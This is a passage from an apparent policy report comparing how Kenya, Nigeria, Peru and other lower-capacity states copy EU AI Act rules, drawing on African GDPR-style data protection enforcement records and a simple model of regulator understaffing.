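The best source on poorer countries is the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, a survey of 135 countries by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026). They recruited a researcher for each country and checked whether government documents covered 17 topics, from gender equality and children's rights to safety and public procurement. The data run from November 2023 to September 2025.

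Between the first and second editions, the number of topics covered by the average country's documents rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. But 78 percent of the coverage in the South was non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the North. Only nine of the 76 gains in enforceability between editions were in the South.

The last figure overstates the gap between North and South. The EU AI Act and related EU laws account for 51 of the 76 gains, because the Index counts them separately for each of the 21 member states it assessed. Without them, the North has sixteen gains and the South nine. The nine can't include every new binding rule, since Peru's September 2025 decree alone covers thirteen of the topics. The Index may be counting only topics that moved from soft guidance to binding law. The shares of binding coverage, 22 percent in the South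 and 58 percent in the North, are a safer basis for comparison.

The Index's "Global South" group also includes states that aren't low-capacity, such as Singapore, China and Saudi Arabia, because it follows a UN classification. None of the Index's topics is specifically about frontier models. The nearest is safety and security, which about thirty countries covered for the first time, including Ethiopia, Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria. Adams and colleagues found that rules on this topic mostly concern technical safeguards such as reliability and protection against misuse.

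The study also found signs that governments had acted on their AI documents in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South. Even a training course counted as a sign. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops, while only 28 had set up an independent oversight body.

### Kenya's bill

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill takes some rules from the EU and leaves out others. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the bill, which had its first reading in April 2026. In October the Senate's technology committee rejected it because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). On 4 December Whitehead reported that the committee wanted the Senate to drop the bill and wait for a national policy (*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour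 of National Policy*, 2026). Kenya already had a national strategy and a draft policy by August, according to Capital FM (*Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?*, 2026).

The official digest, Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), describes a new Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. It lists sixteen functions for the Office, although one, keeping a public register of high-risk systems, appears twice. Among other things, the Office would assess risks, audit systems, investigate complaints, run supervised trials for new products and teach the public about AI in every county. The Commissioner would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management. Money would come from the National Assembly, from grants and donations, and from whatever the Office collects in the course of its work,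 so the budget would depend on yearly political decisions and, quite possibly, on foreign donors.

The maximum penalty is a fine of five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Ngugi also mentions fines based on a company's turnover, but the digest doesn't list any. A fine of this size would be negligible for OpenAI but could close a start-up in Nairobi. Prison is the more serious threat because it extends to directors who knew of an offence and failed to take proper care to prevent it, although Kenya could most easily enforce this against directors who live there.

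CIO Africa's *Kenya tables AI bill proposing regulator risk rules and penalties* describes the bill's approach as aligned with the EU AI Act, which is accurate for one half of the Act.

| Element of the EU AI Act | In Kenya's bill? |
|---|---|
| Ban on uses with unacceptable risk | Yes |
| Stricter duties for high-risk uses | Yes, with agriculture added to the list of sectors |
| Risk assessment before a high-risk system goes into use | Yes |
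| Conformity checks and monitoring after release | Yes, all by the new Office |
| Public register of high-risk systems | Yes |
| Supervised trials ("regulatory sandboxes") | Yes |
| Extra duties for models above a compute threshold | No |
| Duty on the developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities | No |

This bill would require the Nairobi bank that screens loan applicants to assess its software before using it, but it would not require anyone to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent.

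The drafters adapted what they took. The bill's high-risk areas include agriculture, which isn't on the EU's list but employs a large share of Kenyans. The bill also requires companies to assess the effect of AI on jobs, which the EU Act doesn't, and gives county governments a role. Berkowitz and colleagues thought a borrowed law was more likely to work if it reflected an informed local choice, and by that standard this is better than blind copying. The harder choices come later, because the bill leaves the exact scope of "high-risk" to future regulations (EY, *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). The Office would have to help write those rules while hiring its first staff.

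### Nigeria, Peru, Vietnam and Colombia

Nigeria has put its AI rules into a broader bill from the communications ministry, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill. In July 2026 the newspaper ThisDay ran the headline *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks*, but Schwab and colleagues found that the bill was still in committee at the end of that month.

The Nigerian bill would require companies to assess risks and evaluate their AI. A regulator would accredit private auditors, as regulators already do in finance, and the minister would publish a yearly report on compliance. The auditors could do much of the technical work for the regulator, if Nigeria has enough qualified people. But the bill doesn't require companies to report serious incidents. It also doesn't require them to send every risk assessment to a named authority, so a company could keep an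 assessment to itself and still comply.

Schwab and colleagues describe the Kenyan and Nigerian bills as among the most demanding in their sample for AI providers. The wording supports this, but neither bill ties a duty to what a model can do or how much computation went into training it, something only the EU and South Korea do.

Peru has gone further than either country, because its rules are in force. In September 2025 the prime minister's office issued Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM, which implements an earlier law promoting AI. The office's digital-government secretariat is in charge, so Peru didn't need a new regulator. The decree bans systems that manipulate people through subliminal or deliberately misleading techniques, in language close to the EU's. It classes AI in hiring, education and essential services as high-risk and requires a human rights impact assessment before use. Adams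 and colleagues found no other country in the Global South with binding rules on so many topics.

Yet for Peru, Schwab and colleagues record only some prohibitions in a criminal statute and no provision on evaluating general-purpose AI. The two studies don't really conflict. Schwab and colleagues counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI or its particular dangers, while Peru's decree regulates AI by how people use it, which would explain why so little of it appears in their count. Peru has adopted many of the EU's rules on AI applications in binding form, but none of its duties to evaluate models.

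Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and makes the existing science and technology ministry the lead authority. The law is too recent to be included in the Global Index, and Vietnam wasn't one of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping.

Colombia has a proposal for a general AI law, Bill 025, but its clearest binding rules apply to the state. In September 2025, the Attorney General's office and the Ombudsman jointly directed public bodies to disclose the purpose, data and developer of the algorithms they use. The directive also provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation. It does not address dangerous capabilities in the models that officials buy, but a small regulator can enforce it more easily than a duty on a foreign company because the officials who must comply work for the same government.

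Other binding rules in poorer states come from older areas of law. Bangladesh's Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025 makes it a crime to use digital tools, explicitly including AI, to create or spread certain harmful content. Ethiopia's data protection law lets people contest decisions that a machine made alone. The Kyrgyz Republic's new Digital Code goes a little further by requiring risk assessments for AI systems.

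### Offices that exist on paper

Several governments, including those of Bangladesh and Rwanda described earlier, have announced AI regulators but haven't managed to open them. Ghana's national AI strategy proposes a Responsible AI Office like Rwanda's. Kenya's Commissioner will probably remain a proposal too if the Senate follows its committee's recommendation.

Better-off countries also struggle to create AI regulators with real powers. Schwab and colleagues' sample includes 31 public bodies that governments created specifically for AI. Only four have enforcement powers. They are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and the Kenyan office, which doesn't exist yet.

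Peru and Vietnam gave the job of administering AI rules to existing offices, and both have rules in force. Kenya tied its bill to a new institution and has neither the institution nor rules in force. Three countries are too few to prove much, but the contrast fits the advice of Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, who warned against giving demanding tasks to organisations too weak to perform them. An existing ministry already has paid staff and a building when the law takes effect, though it may lack anyone who understands machine learning.

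### Why countries leave out the model tier

The simplest reason to copy the rules for AI applications is that a ministry can summon a local bank or hospital, but a frontier developer has its engineers and most of its assets abroad. Schwab and colleagues found that duties tend to fall on whoever an existing regulator already supervises. From this point of view, copying these rules is a sensible choice for a state that can reach a model's users but not its developer.

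The model tier is also harder to copy. A drafter can take the EU's list of high-risk uses, add agriculture and have something that makes sense on its own. The duties on models, however, depend on a compute threshold that someone has to update and on a Code of Practice far more detailed than the statute. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in the mapping that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, fifteen do so only by describing it or naming what it produces, such as text or images, so their definitions can't separate a frontier model from a modest chatbot.

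Timing may have played a part. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and EU lawmakers added one during the negotiations. Brazil's bill dates from 2023 and Chile's from May 2024, two months before the final Act appeared in the EU's official journal, so these early imitators were working from a text that was still changing. Timing can't explain Kenya's bill, which came out in 2026.

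The dangers that voters and officials can see may also influence which rules states copy. Outside the EU, the risk assessment duties in the mapping mostly concern fundamental rights and general harm to society. In the whole sample, only eleven risk assessment provisions mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five of those are EU rules that apply before a model's release. A legislator in Nairobi will have heard from constituents about deepfakes and unfair loan decisions, but from very few about bioweapons.

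Miller's list of motives for borrowing law helps explain why these governments copy rules. Prestige is visible in Kenya, where the bill's stated purposes include bringing the country into line with international AI standards. Outside influence also plays a part, more through donors and advisers than through threats. Robert Opp, the UN Development Programme's chief digital officer, writes in a foreword to the Global Index that the programme supports AI strategies and related work in more than 50 countries. Germany's development agency supported both Rwanda's policy and Ghana's strategy, and The Future Society, a nonprofit where one of the mapping's authors works, advised on both. The shared advisers may be why both countries planned a Responsible AI Office.

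None of this shows that donors pushed anyone to copy the EU. There is stronger evidence about what they prefer to pay for. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, writes in another foreword to the Index that people in his field favour work that is "measurable, fundable, and less contested" and are slower to pay for independent oversight or for ways to put harm right. Rankings can add to this problem. Countries earn points in the Index for having a framework as well as for carrying it out, so a new document can raise a score before any official acts on it, which is the kind of incentive Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe.

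Companies' influence on the drafting is harder to trace, but their resistance is clearer once a bill is public. In Chile, experts told Schwab and colleagues that business, academics and civil society all opposed a government text modelled closely on the EU Act, and that the administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it. In Kenya, the committee worried about local developers. Ngugi describes an industry of start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health and lending, with thin margins and no compliance staff. Such firms have good reason to oppose application-level rules but would lose little from a duty that applied only to the largest models, so a narrow frontier law might meet less resistance at home than the bill the committee rejected.

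Adams and colleagues add that governments in the South want investment and depend on infrastructure that foreign technology companies control. Dhar says these states have little bargaining power because they have to regulate products they rely on and can't replace. This would explain why so many of them choose guidance over binding law. It explains less well why Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted stricter rules than Japan or Singapore. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries with smaller AI industries are more ambitious regulators, but say their data can't answer the question. Perhaps proposing a strict law carries little risk when few people expect it to pass.

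The EU AI Act also offers no formal status to countries that copy it. By contrast, the EU can recognise another country's data protection law as adequate, which makes it easier for companies there to receive data from Europe. A Kenyan company that wants to sell high-risk AI software in Europe has to meet the EU's rules whether or not Kenya has copied them. Switzerland has very little AI law of its own, and experts consulted for the mapping attributed this to the EU Act's reach across the border. A government that expects its exporters to comply with the EU's rules anyway may see no reason to pay for a second regulator.

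### Does the AI Act have few imitators?

Sceptics of the Brussels effect argue that few countries have followed the AI Act, and they are right if following means enacting a copy of the whole Act. In the mapping, South Korea is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with binding duties that depend on a model's training compute. Even Korea changed the EU's test, setting a threshold ten times higher and requiring that a model also be state of the art and pose a serious enough risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the extra duties in the EU but not in Korea.

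Four of the nineteen non-EU jurisdictions in the sample (Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria) have comprehensive AI bills with mandatory duties. Peru's decree and Vietnam's law also sort AI by risk. Schwab and colleagues found that countries had adopted the EU's high-risk classification, but none had adopted its classification of general-purpose AI models by name.

But drafts are weak evidence of influence. Brazil's bill has been before Congress for more than three years, Chile's has lost government support, and a committee wants Kenya's dropped. The EU has also weakened its own example by postponing its high-risk rules, and Peru's decree came into force before them. Countries that copied the application tier chose the part of the Act that the EU has been slowest to apply.

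The record so far fits Crum's prediction that regulators would watch one another and borrow selectively. None of the low-capacity states whose texts Schwab and colleagues examined has enacted a duty on the developer of a frontier model, and Kenya and Nigeria haven't drafted one that depends on a model's capabilities. We can therefore still judge only by analogy how such a duty would work in states like these.

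## What happened when countries copied the GDPR?

The closest precedent for the spread of the EU's AI rules is its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, before it collects someone's data, and that person can ask the company to show, correct or delete the data. Companies must assess risky projects in advance and report serious leaks. Each member state has an independent data protection authority (DPA), which investigates complaints and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

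Many countries with small regulators now have laws similar to the GDPR, so there is direct evidence of what happens when such countries adopt EU-style digital rules. This evidence applies to frontier AI only by analogy.

### How data protection law spread

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Only about 30 of the 172 countries have adopted theirs since 2020, an average of 5.4 a year, so most already had a law when the GDPR was new.

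Many of the older laws also have European roots. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already restricted transfers of Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection. In 2001, Cape Verde passed Africa's first national data protection law, which it based on Portugal's, and France helped French-speaking African countries develop theirs, according to *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025). Regional bodies also provided templates. West African states agreed on a common act in 2010, and southern African states got a model law in 2013 through an International Telecommunication Union project. In 2014, the African Union adopted the Malabo Convention, its own treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, but the treaty took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed.

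In January 2024, 36 of the African Union's 55 members had a comprehensive data privacy law, and a third of those laws were less than five years old (Juma and Faturoti, *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, 2025). The other two dozen or so date from before 2019, but governments keep amending them, and some have moved closer to the GDPR as a result. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

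A stricter test is whether a country's law matches the GDPR on a particular point. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, rated national rules on sending personal data abroad. By the end of 2024, 71 of 158 countries had rules at least as strict as the GDPR's, including the EU's own members. They rated Nigeria's rules one level below the GDPR's and South Africa's two levels below, although critics and admirers often list both countries' laws among the GDPR's copies.

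The borrowed laws also contain things the GDPR doesn't. Raji and colleagues read the laws of 20 African countries that were available in English. All 20 require organisations to register with the authority or notify it before they process data, a general duty that the EU dropped when it replaced the 1995 directive. All 20 also provide for criminal penalties. (The three coders agreed poorly at first and much better after discussing their readings, so smaller differences between the laws deserve some caution.)

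The EU has influenced other countries' data protection laws in several ways. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Governments have a more direct reason to legislate if they want an *adequacy decision*, the European Commission's finding that a country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Data can then be transferred to that country without extra safeguards. One study linked these decisions to increases in digital trade of up to 14 percent, according to *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a critique by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which campaigns for lighter regulation of data and AI. The EU and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states also committed by treaty, in the Samoa Agreement of November 2023, to having data protection laws and independent authorities.

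Few of the countries that copied EU law have been rewarded with an adequacy decision. When the Center wrote, the Commission had 16 such decisions in force, and Argentina and Uruguay were the only countries in the Global South that had one. The EU supported Kenya's data protection bill and later presented it as a model, but Kenya still had no adequacy decision. Kenya's enforcement record suggests that its government is still interested in the law, which would be surprising if it had copied the law only to please Brussels.

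### From statute to first fine

After passing a data protection law, a government has to set up an authority, appoint its head and fund it before it can decide any cases. Many African governments have stalled for years partway through these steps.

About 45 African countries had a data protection law by January 2026, when Burundi's National Assembly adopted one, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026). Tech Hive counted 35 data protection authorities in its update for July and August 2025, when Madagascar appointed the board of its commission, and the Republic of Congo has since opened another. Yellow Card, a payments company, counted 39 "fully operational" authorities (WeeTracker, *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up*, 2026). The difference may come from countries such as Rwanda and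 Zimbabwe, which gave the job to an existing agency. On these counts, between six and nine countries have a law but no authority to enforce it.

There are examples of the later steps but no reliable totals. The Republic of Congo appointed its commission's leaders by decree on the last day of 2025. After that step, lack of money is a common obstacle. King'ori and Dorwart (2022) found in *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent* that most of the authorities' planning documents listed it as a major barrier. In Mauritius the authority complained that a budget cut had left it unable to hire competent staff, and in Nigeria somebody sued the government for failing to fund the regulator, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

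According to published accounts, authorities in at least seven countries have imposed sanctions: Angola, Côte d'Ivoire, Eswatini, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tunisia. The true number is probably higher, because the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative found that African authorities were much more secretive about their work than European ones (Development Diaries, *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*). Uganda got its first criminal conviction for a data protection offence in July 2025, when a director of a digital lender went to prison for using personal data without consent.

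| Country | Law | Authority | Gap | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Verde | 2001 | 2015 | 14 years | None published by May 2022 |
| Angola | 2011 | 2016 | 5 years | $150,000 against the phone company Africell in 2023, possibly not the first |
| Kenya | 2019 | November 2020 | About 1 year | First in December 2022 |
| Nigeria | 2023 | Bureau in 2022, Commission in 2023 | None | ₦10 million against a lender in 2021, under an earlier regulation |

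Nigeria, unusually, began enforcing data protection rules before it had a data protection statute. Its information technology agency issued a regulation under its existing powers and fined a digital lender two years before parliament passed the Act. But powerful companies disputed whether the regulation was binding, which was one reason the country needed a statute.

Cape Verde had Africa's oldest data protection law but went fourteen years without an authority to enforce it. By 2022 the authority it eventually set up had issued 1,307 authorisations but published no fines or penalties. King'ori and Dorwart found that authorities elsewhere also preferred authorisations and registration, and thought the cost of investigations might explain this. Egypt passed its law in 2020 and still had no authority two years later, although its Personal Data Protection Centre was issuing guidelines by early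 2026.

Tunisia is a stronger case. Its authority encouraged people to complain from the start, particularly around the 2019 presidential election, and issued 117 fines in 2020. But Tunisia's law dates from 2004, before the GDPR, so its record is evidence that a North African authority can enforce data protection law, not that a copy of the GDPR works.

### Kenya and Nigeria

Both countries wrote their current laws after the GDPR and borrowed many of its concepts. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner started small, with ten of its 92 approved staff in 2021, when it expected to fall 76 percent short of the resources its plan required. In the year to June 2025, it spent almost all of its budget of KSh 860.3 million (about $6.7 million). It opened three regional offices and hired more staff, although Treasury money still arrived late (Office of the Auditor-General, Kenya, *Report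 of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*).

The May 2025 figures below come from the authority's own application for an international award (Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, Kenya, *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form*, 2025), and the January 2026 figures come from a news report (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). All are running totals.

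| Kenya | To 31 May 2025 | To January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 7,611 | 9,061 |
| Determinations (formal rulings) | 247 | 357 |
| Enforcement notices | 112 | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 19 | 20 |
| Compensation orders | 134 | 184 |
| Cases settled by mediation or similar means | 52 | 84 |

About one complaint in 25 has led to a formal ruling, and about one in 450 to a penalty. The authority told the award judges that it had resolved 7,497 complaints, far more than its rulings and settlements can account for. It must have rejected most of the rest or closed them less formally.

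Compensation orders outnumber penalty notices nine to one. Between the two dates, the authority ordered compensation fifty more times and issued only one new penalty. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Data Protection Crackdown* put the average "fine" in 51 rulings from 2024 at KSh 522,308 (roughly $4,000), but most of these must have been compensation, because the authority had issued only 19 penalty notices in total by May 2025. Compensation gives victims a good reason to complain. Thousands of Kenyans evidently find the law useful, so it seems to meet the condition Berkowitz and colleagues stressed, that there be local demand for the law.

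Nigeria's record is harder to judge. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 117 investigations in 2022, 177 in 2023, 213 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The Commission calls its approach "restorative rather than punitive", and the Act allows it to issue warnings or charge "remedial fees" instead of imposing penalties. Its table of enforcement work describes twelve kinds of violation but doesn't name any offenders or state the size of any fines.

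Nigeria has done more to build an industry around compliance. By 2025 it had registered 38,661 organisations "of major importance" and licensed 306 private firms to help organisations comply and file yearly audits. The Commission's compliance revenue rose from ₦94 million in 2022 to almost ₦5 billion in 2025. But organisations filed only 3,327 audit returns for 2024–25, down from 4,691 the year before and fewer than one for every eleven on the register. Some registered organisations may not have had to file. Even so, Nigeria received few audits despite licensing many auditors, and its digital economy bill, which would also rely on private auditors for AI, could have the same problem.

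Juma and Faturoti attribute much of the difference between the countries to funding and independence. Kenya's National Assembly funds its authority directly, whereas Nigeria's authority gets some of its funding from other regulators, which may then influence it. Nigeria's commissioner is also subordinate to a governing council. Kenya's authority has to decide a complaint within 90 days. Nigeria's authority promises a decision within 45 days of a preliminary conference with the parties, but sets no deadline for holding the conference. Neither authority is fully independent, since both countries' laws let a minister issue directives to the authority.

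### The digital lenders

In both countries, many complaints concern digital lenders, which make small loans through phone apps. Kenya's authority received more than 1,000 complaints in the period Juma and Faturoti studied and formally admitted 555, 54 percent of them about digital lending. It audited 40 lenders and issued at least three penalty notices and five enforcement notices.

One lender, Mulla Pride, drew six complaints in 40 days in the autumn of 2023. It had repeatedly called and texted people to demand repayment of loans that others had taken out, and threatened them with worse. Juma and Faturoti link these complaints to a fine of KSh 2,975,000. But in its award application, the authority dates a fine of exactly that amount, against a digital lender, to September 2023, before most of the six complaints arrived. If that lender was Mulla Pride, the fine didn't stop these practices.

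Nigeria had over 400 reported cases. In one, a lender threatened to embarrass a man who had missed a payment, then got into his phone and spread confidential information about him. When the Commission called the company to a conference, the company denied being a lender or having any connection with the phone numbers. Even when the harm is obvious and a witness is willing to help, a regulator can have trouble establishing who it is dealing with.

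Both countries also control which lenders may operate. Kenya had approved at least 32 of more than 400 applicants, while Nigeria had approved about 203 and delisted 47. Being excluded from the market probably worries a small lender more than a fine does. Exclusion works here because all the lender's customers are in the country.

### Whichever is lower, whichever is higher

The two countries calculate their largest fines in opposite ways:

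- **Kenya:** the smaller of KSh 5 million and 1 percent of annual turnover.
- **Nigeria:** for organisations of major importance, the larger of ₦10 million and 2 percent of annual gross revenue.

Take a company with annual revenue of $1 billion. The dollar values of the fixed sums are approximate.

| | Percentage of revenue | Fixed sum | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $10 million | $39,000 | $39,000 |
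| Nigeria | $20 million | $7,000 | $20 million |
| EU | $40 million | $23 million | $40 million |

Nigeria's maximum fine is about 500 times Kenya's. Kenya's maximum rises with a company's turnover but stops at KSh 5 million once turnover passes KSh 500 million (about $3.9 million), so OpenAI would face the same maximum as a mid-sized Nairobi retailer. Kenya's data protection authority imposed that maximum in its first penalty, fining the phone maker Oppo for posting someone's photo on Instagram without consent and then ignoring an enforcement notice.

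The Kenyan rule does protect small firms. A shop with a turnover of KSh 2 million can't be fined more than KSh 20,000. But Juma and Faturoti point out that a large company can treat such fines as a running cost, and suggest adding a fine for each day a violation continues.

Nigeria has occasionally used its greater freedom to impose large fines. It fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000, roughly four times the total of Kenya's fines in 2023, and its cases against Meta involve much larger sums. Yet Juma and Faturoti consider Kenya the better enforcer because it has a functioning system for handling complaints. A parliament can fix a weak fine rule by changing "lower" to "higher", but Kenya needed several years and a growing budget to build an office that can process thousands of complaints.

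### Weak enforcement inside the EU

The GDPR is hard to enforce in Europe too, so not every weak result can be blamed on transplantation. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* records a €530 million fine against TikTok, roughly ninety times the Kenyan authority's yearly budget. But large fines lead to long disputes. Ireland raised a fine against WhatsApp to €225 million only after the board of European authorities issued a binding decision. WhatsApp's challenge then reached the EU's Court of Justice, while its parent company, Meta, was pursuing several other appeals against Irish fines, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. EU lawmakers also had to negotiate a separate regulation on how national authorities handle cross-border cases.

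Ireland leads many GDPR cases because large technology companies have their European headquarters there. One national authority therefore has to enforce the law against some of the world's richest companies on behalf of the whole EU. A country that copies the law faces the same mismatch, usually with a smaller authority and without other regulators that can press it to act.

Kenya issued one penalty for every 450 complaints, which looks low. But to judge how much the law weakened when Kenya copied the GDPR, we would need to compare the share of complaints that end in a remedy in Kenya with the share in Ireland or Spain.

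### What the copies cost

Rules that make it harder to send data abroad might encourage companies to process more of it at home. Kässi and Lehdonvirta provide the most careful evidence on how such rules affect where data centres are located. They tracked data centre openings in 158 countries and looked at what happened after a country first adopted transfer rules at least as strict as the GDPR's.

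Data centre openings did not measurably change in most countries that copied the GDPR, but they rose by about a third in economies concentrated in consumer-facing industries, where personal data matters most. A rough estimate is that those economies would have had about 22 percent fewer data centre sites without the rules. Openings of crypto-mining centres, which don't depend on personal data, did not change, so a general data centre boom or government support for data centres is unlikely to explain the rise.

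Poorer countries had the same compliance duties but no measurable increase in data centres. Some growth there may have been missed, because the database covers large companies with public filings better than small local operators. The study also rates the law as written, not as enforced. Kässi and Lehdonvirta defend this choice by arguing that a data centre lasts for many years, so investors have to consider how strictly a future regulator might apply the law. If they are right, a law can impose costs even while its regulator is inactive.

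The Center for Data Innovation goes much further and calls the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". Its best evidence comes from Europe. One study it cites found that the GDPR led EU firms to cut data storage by 26 percent and data processing by 15 percent relative to American firms. Another found that profits fell by an average of 8.1 percent, with smaller businesses bearing most of the burden. Compliance may well be harder still for a small Kenyan company, but these studies didn't measure that.

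The Center's evidence on the Global South is weaker. It cites an estimate that restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1 percent between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in 2018. It also treats the GDPR as a rule that keeps data at home, although the GDPR allows transfers under conditions. Kässi and Lehdonvirta rate it two levels below the regimes of China and Egypt, which require approval for every transfer.

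The critique makes a good argument about Cape Verde's authorisations, although it assigns to 2022 a total that had built up since 2015. When a small authority has to approve transfers one by one, it has less time to investigate abuses, and companies have to wait for permission to do something that is usually harmless. The Center's figures for Brazil suggest another drawback, which is that foreign firms were well placed to profit from the new demand for compliance. In 2021, 17 Western suppliers of privacy technology were operating there, compared with four domestic ones.

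### How far the comparison carries to frontier AI

Privacy regulators and frontier AI regulators both depend on information that companies hold. Nigeria's data protection commission found that organisations often copy and paste privacy notices that don't match what they do with people's data. It also found that some dismiss reportable breaches as insignificant, perhaps because they fear punishment. An authority that collects safety frameworks and incident reports from AI developers should expect similar problems.

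The biggest difference between enforcing data protection rules and frontier AI safety rules is how cases start. In data protection, a complaint often triggers the investigation. A Kenyan who receives threats from a lender about a stranger's loan knows something is wrong and has the messages on her phone. When she complains, the authority gets a suspect and most of the evidence without spending money to find them. If it rules in her favour, it can order the lender to pay her.

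No victims can complain about a dangerous model capability until it causes harm, and before then perhaps only a few of the developer's engineers know about the danger. Once there are victims, the rule has already failed, and compensation would be a poor substitute for prevention. The closest equivalent to a complainant is an employee who reports the company, and most employees who could do this live far from Nairobi or Abuja.

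Some privacy violations are hidden from their victims too. Nigeria's Commission strongly suspects that companies have used automated decisions, particularly in credit scoring, to refuse benefits to people who never learned the real reason. An authority has to look for such cases itself. Kenya's authority carried out 46 audits and inspections in the year to June 2025, and had registered more than 15,000 organisations by January 2026. This proactive work is the part of data protection most like frontier supervision, and Kenya has done far less of it than complaint handling.

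Kenya's data protection authority has sometimes acted on its own initiative. In 2023 it suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises to create digital identities, and after a court ruling it confirmed that the company had deleted the data. But anyone could see the scanning, whereas officials can't learn what an AI model is capable of through casual observation.

Frontier regulation has one practical advantage in that it covers only a few companies, while Nigeria's data protection register lists more than 38,000 organisations. However, a privacy authority can learn from thousands of small cases, where a mistake usually does limited damage. A frontier AI regulator in a small state might wait years for its first serious case, with no routine work to prepare it.

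## What happens to enforcement when a regulator has few staff?

Kenya's data protection authority has issued about one penalty for every 450 complaints, and it is one of the busier authorities in Africa. Whether that's enough depends on what companies expect to happen if they break the law. In the simplest economic model of enforcement, a company complies when

probability of detection and sanction × penalty > what it saves by not complying

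Suppose a company can save $20,000 by skipping a safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $100,000. The company will run the test if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 20 percent. A staff shortage mainly lowers that chance, because officials have to notice the violation, prove it and defend the fine on appeal.

Not every manager makes this calculation. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (Braithwaite, 2005) cites a study of MBA students' willingness to commit corporate crimes. Among students with a personal moral code, the code predicted their intentions better than the threat of punishment did, although the threat also mattered.

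### How overload feeds itself

In this invented example, a regulator has ten inspectors who can each see five cases a year through to a fine, so it can impose 50 fines a year. Violations are easy to spot, and each fine is $100,000. Firms' savings from breaking the rule are spread evenly between zero and $60,000. Each firm judges its chance of being fined by what happened the year before.

In the first case, the inspectors oversee 100 firms, and ten break the rule. The inspectors fine all ten. No firm can save as much as the $100,000 fine by breaking the rule, so everyone complies the next year. The office could recover even if all 100 firms broke the rule at once. It would fine half of them, so the expected penalty would be $50,000. Only the 17 or so firms that save more than that would offend again, and the inspectors could fine all of them.

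Now the same ten inspectors oversee 1,000 firms, and again a tenth of them break the rule.

| Year | Firms breaking the rule | Chance of a fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | $50,000 |
| 2 | 167 | 30% | $30,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 10% | $10,000 |
| 4 | 833 | 6% | $6,000 |
| 5 | 900 | 5.6% | $5,556 |

Each new violator makes a fine less likely for all the others, which tempts more firms to break the rules. The number of violating firms levels off at about 908.

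Two regulators with the same law, staff and budget could end up with opposite records, depending on how many firms break the rule in the first year. If only 80 firms had broken it, the expected penalty would have been $62,500, and violations would have stopped. The tipping point is about 92 firms.

Once violations are common, doubling the staff from ten to twenty inspectors only reduces the number of violators from about 908 to 789. Breaking the loop by hiring alone takes more than thirty inspectors. In this model, doubling the fine has exactly the same effect as doubling the staff and costs the government almost nothing. In practice, firms fight bigger fines harder, and some can't pay them.

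The ten inspectors can also break the loop by concentrating on a few firms. They can handle 50 cases, so they publish a list of 50 firms and promise to fine any that break the rule. Breaking it would save each firm less than the $100,000 fine, so firms that are certain they would be fined comply. The inspectors then still have all 50 cases available and can add another 50 firms to the list. This only works if firms believe the promise, and the office has to tolerate violations by unlisted firms in the meantime.

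### Two experiments in Gujarat

Real regulators have to look for violations, unlike the inspectors in the example, who could see every one without effort. Two field experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat tested ways to find violations more effectively. The state's Pollution Control Board is responsible for about 20,000 industrial plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the Board.

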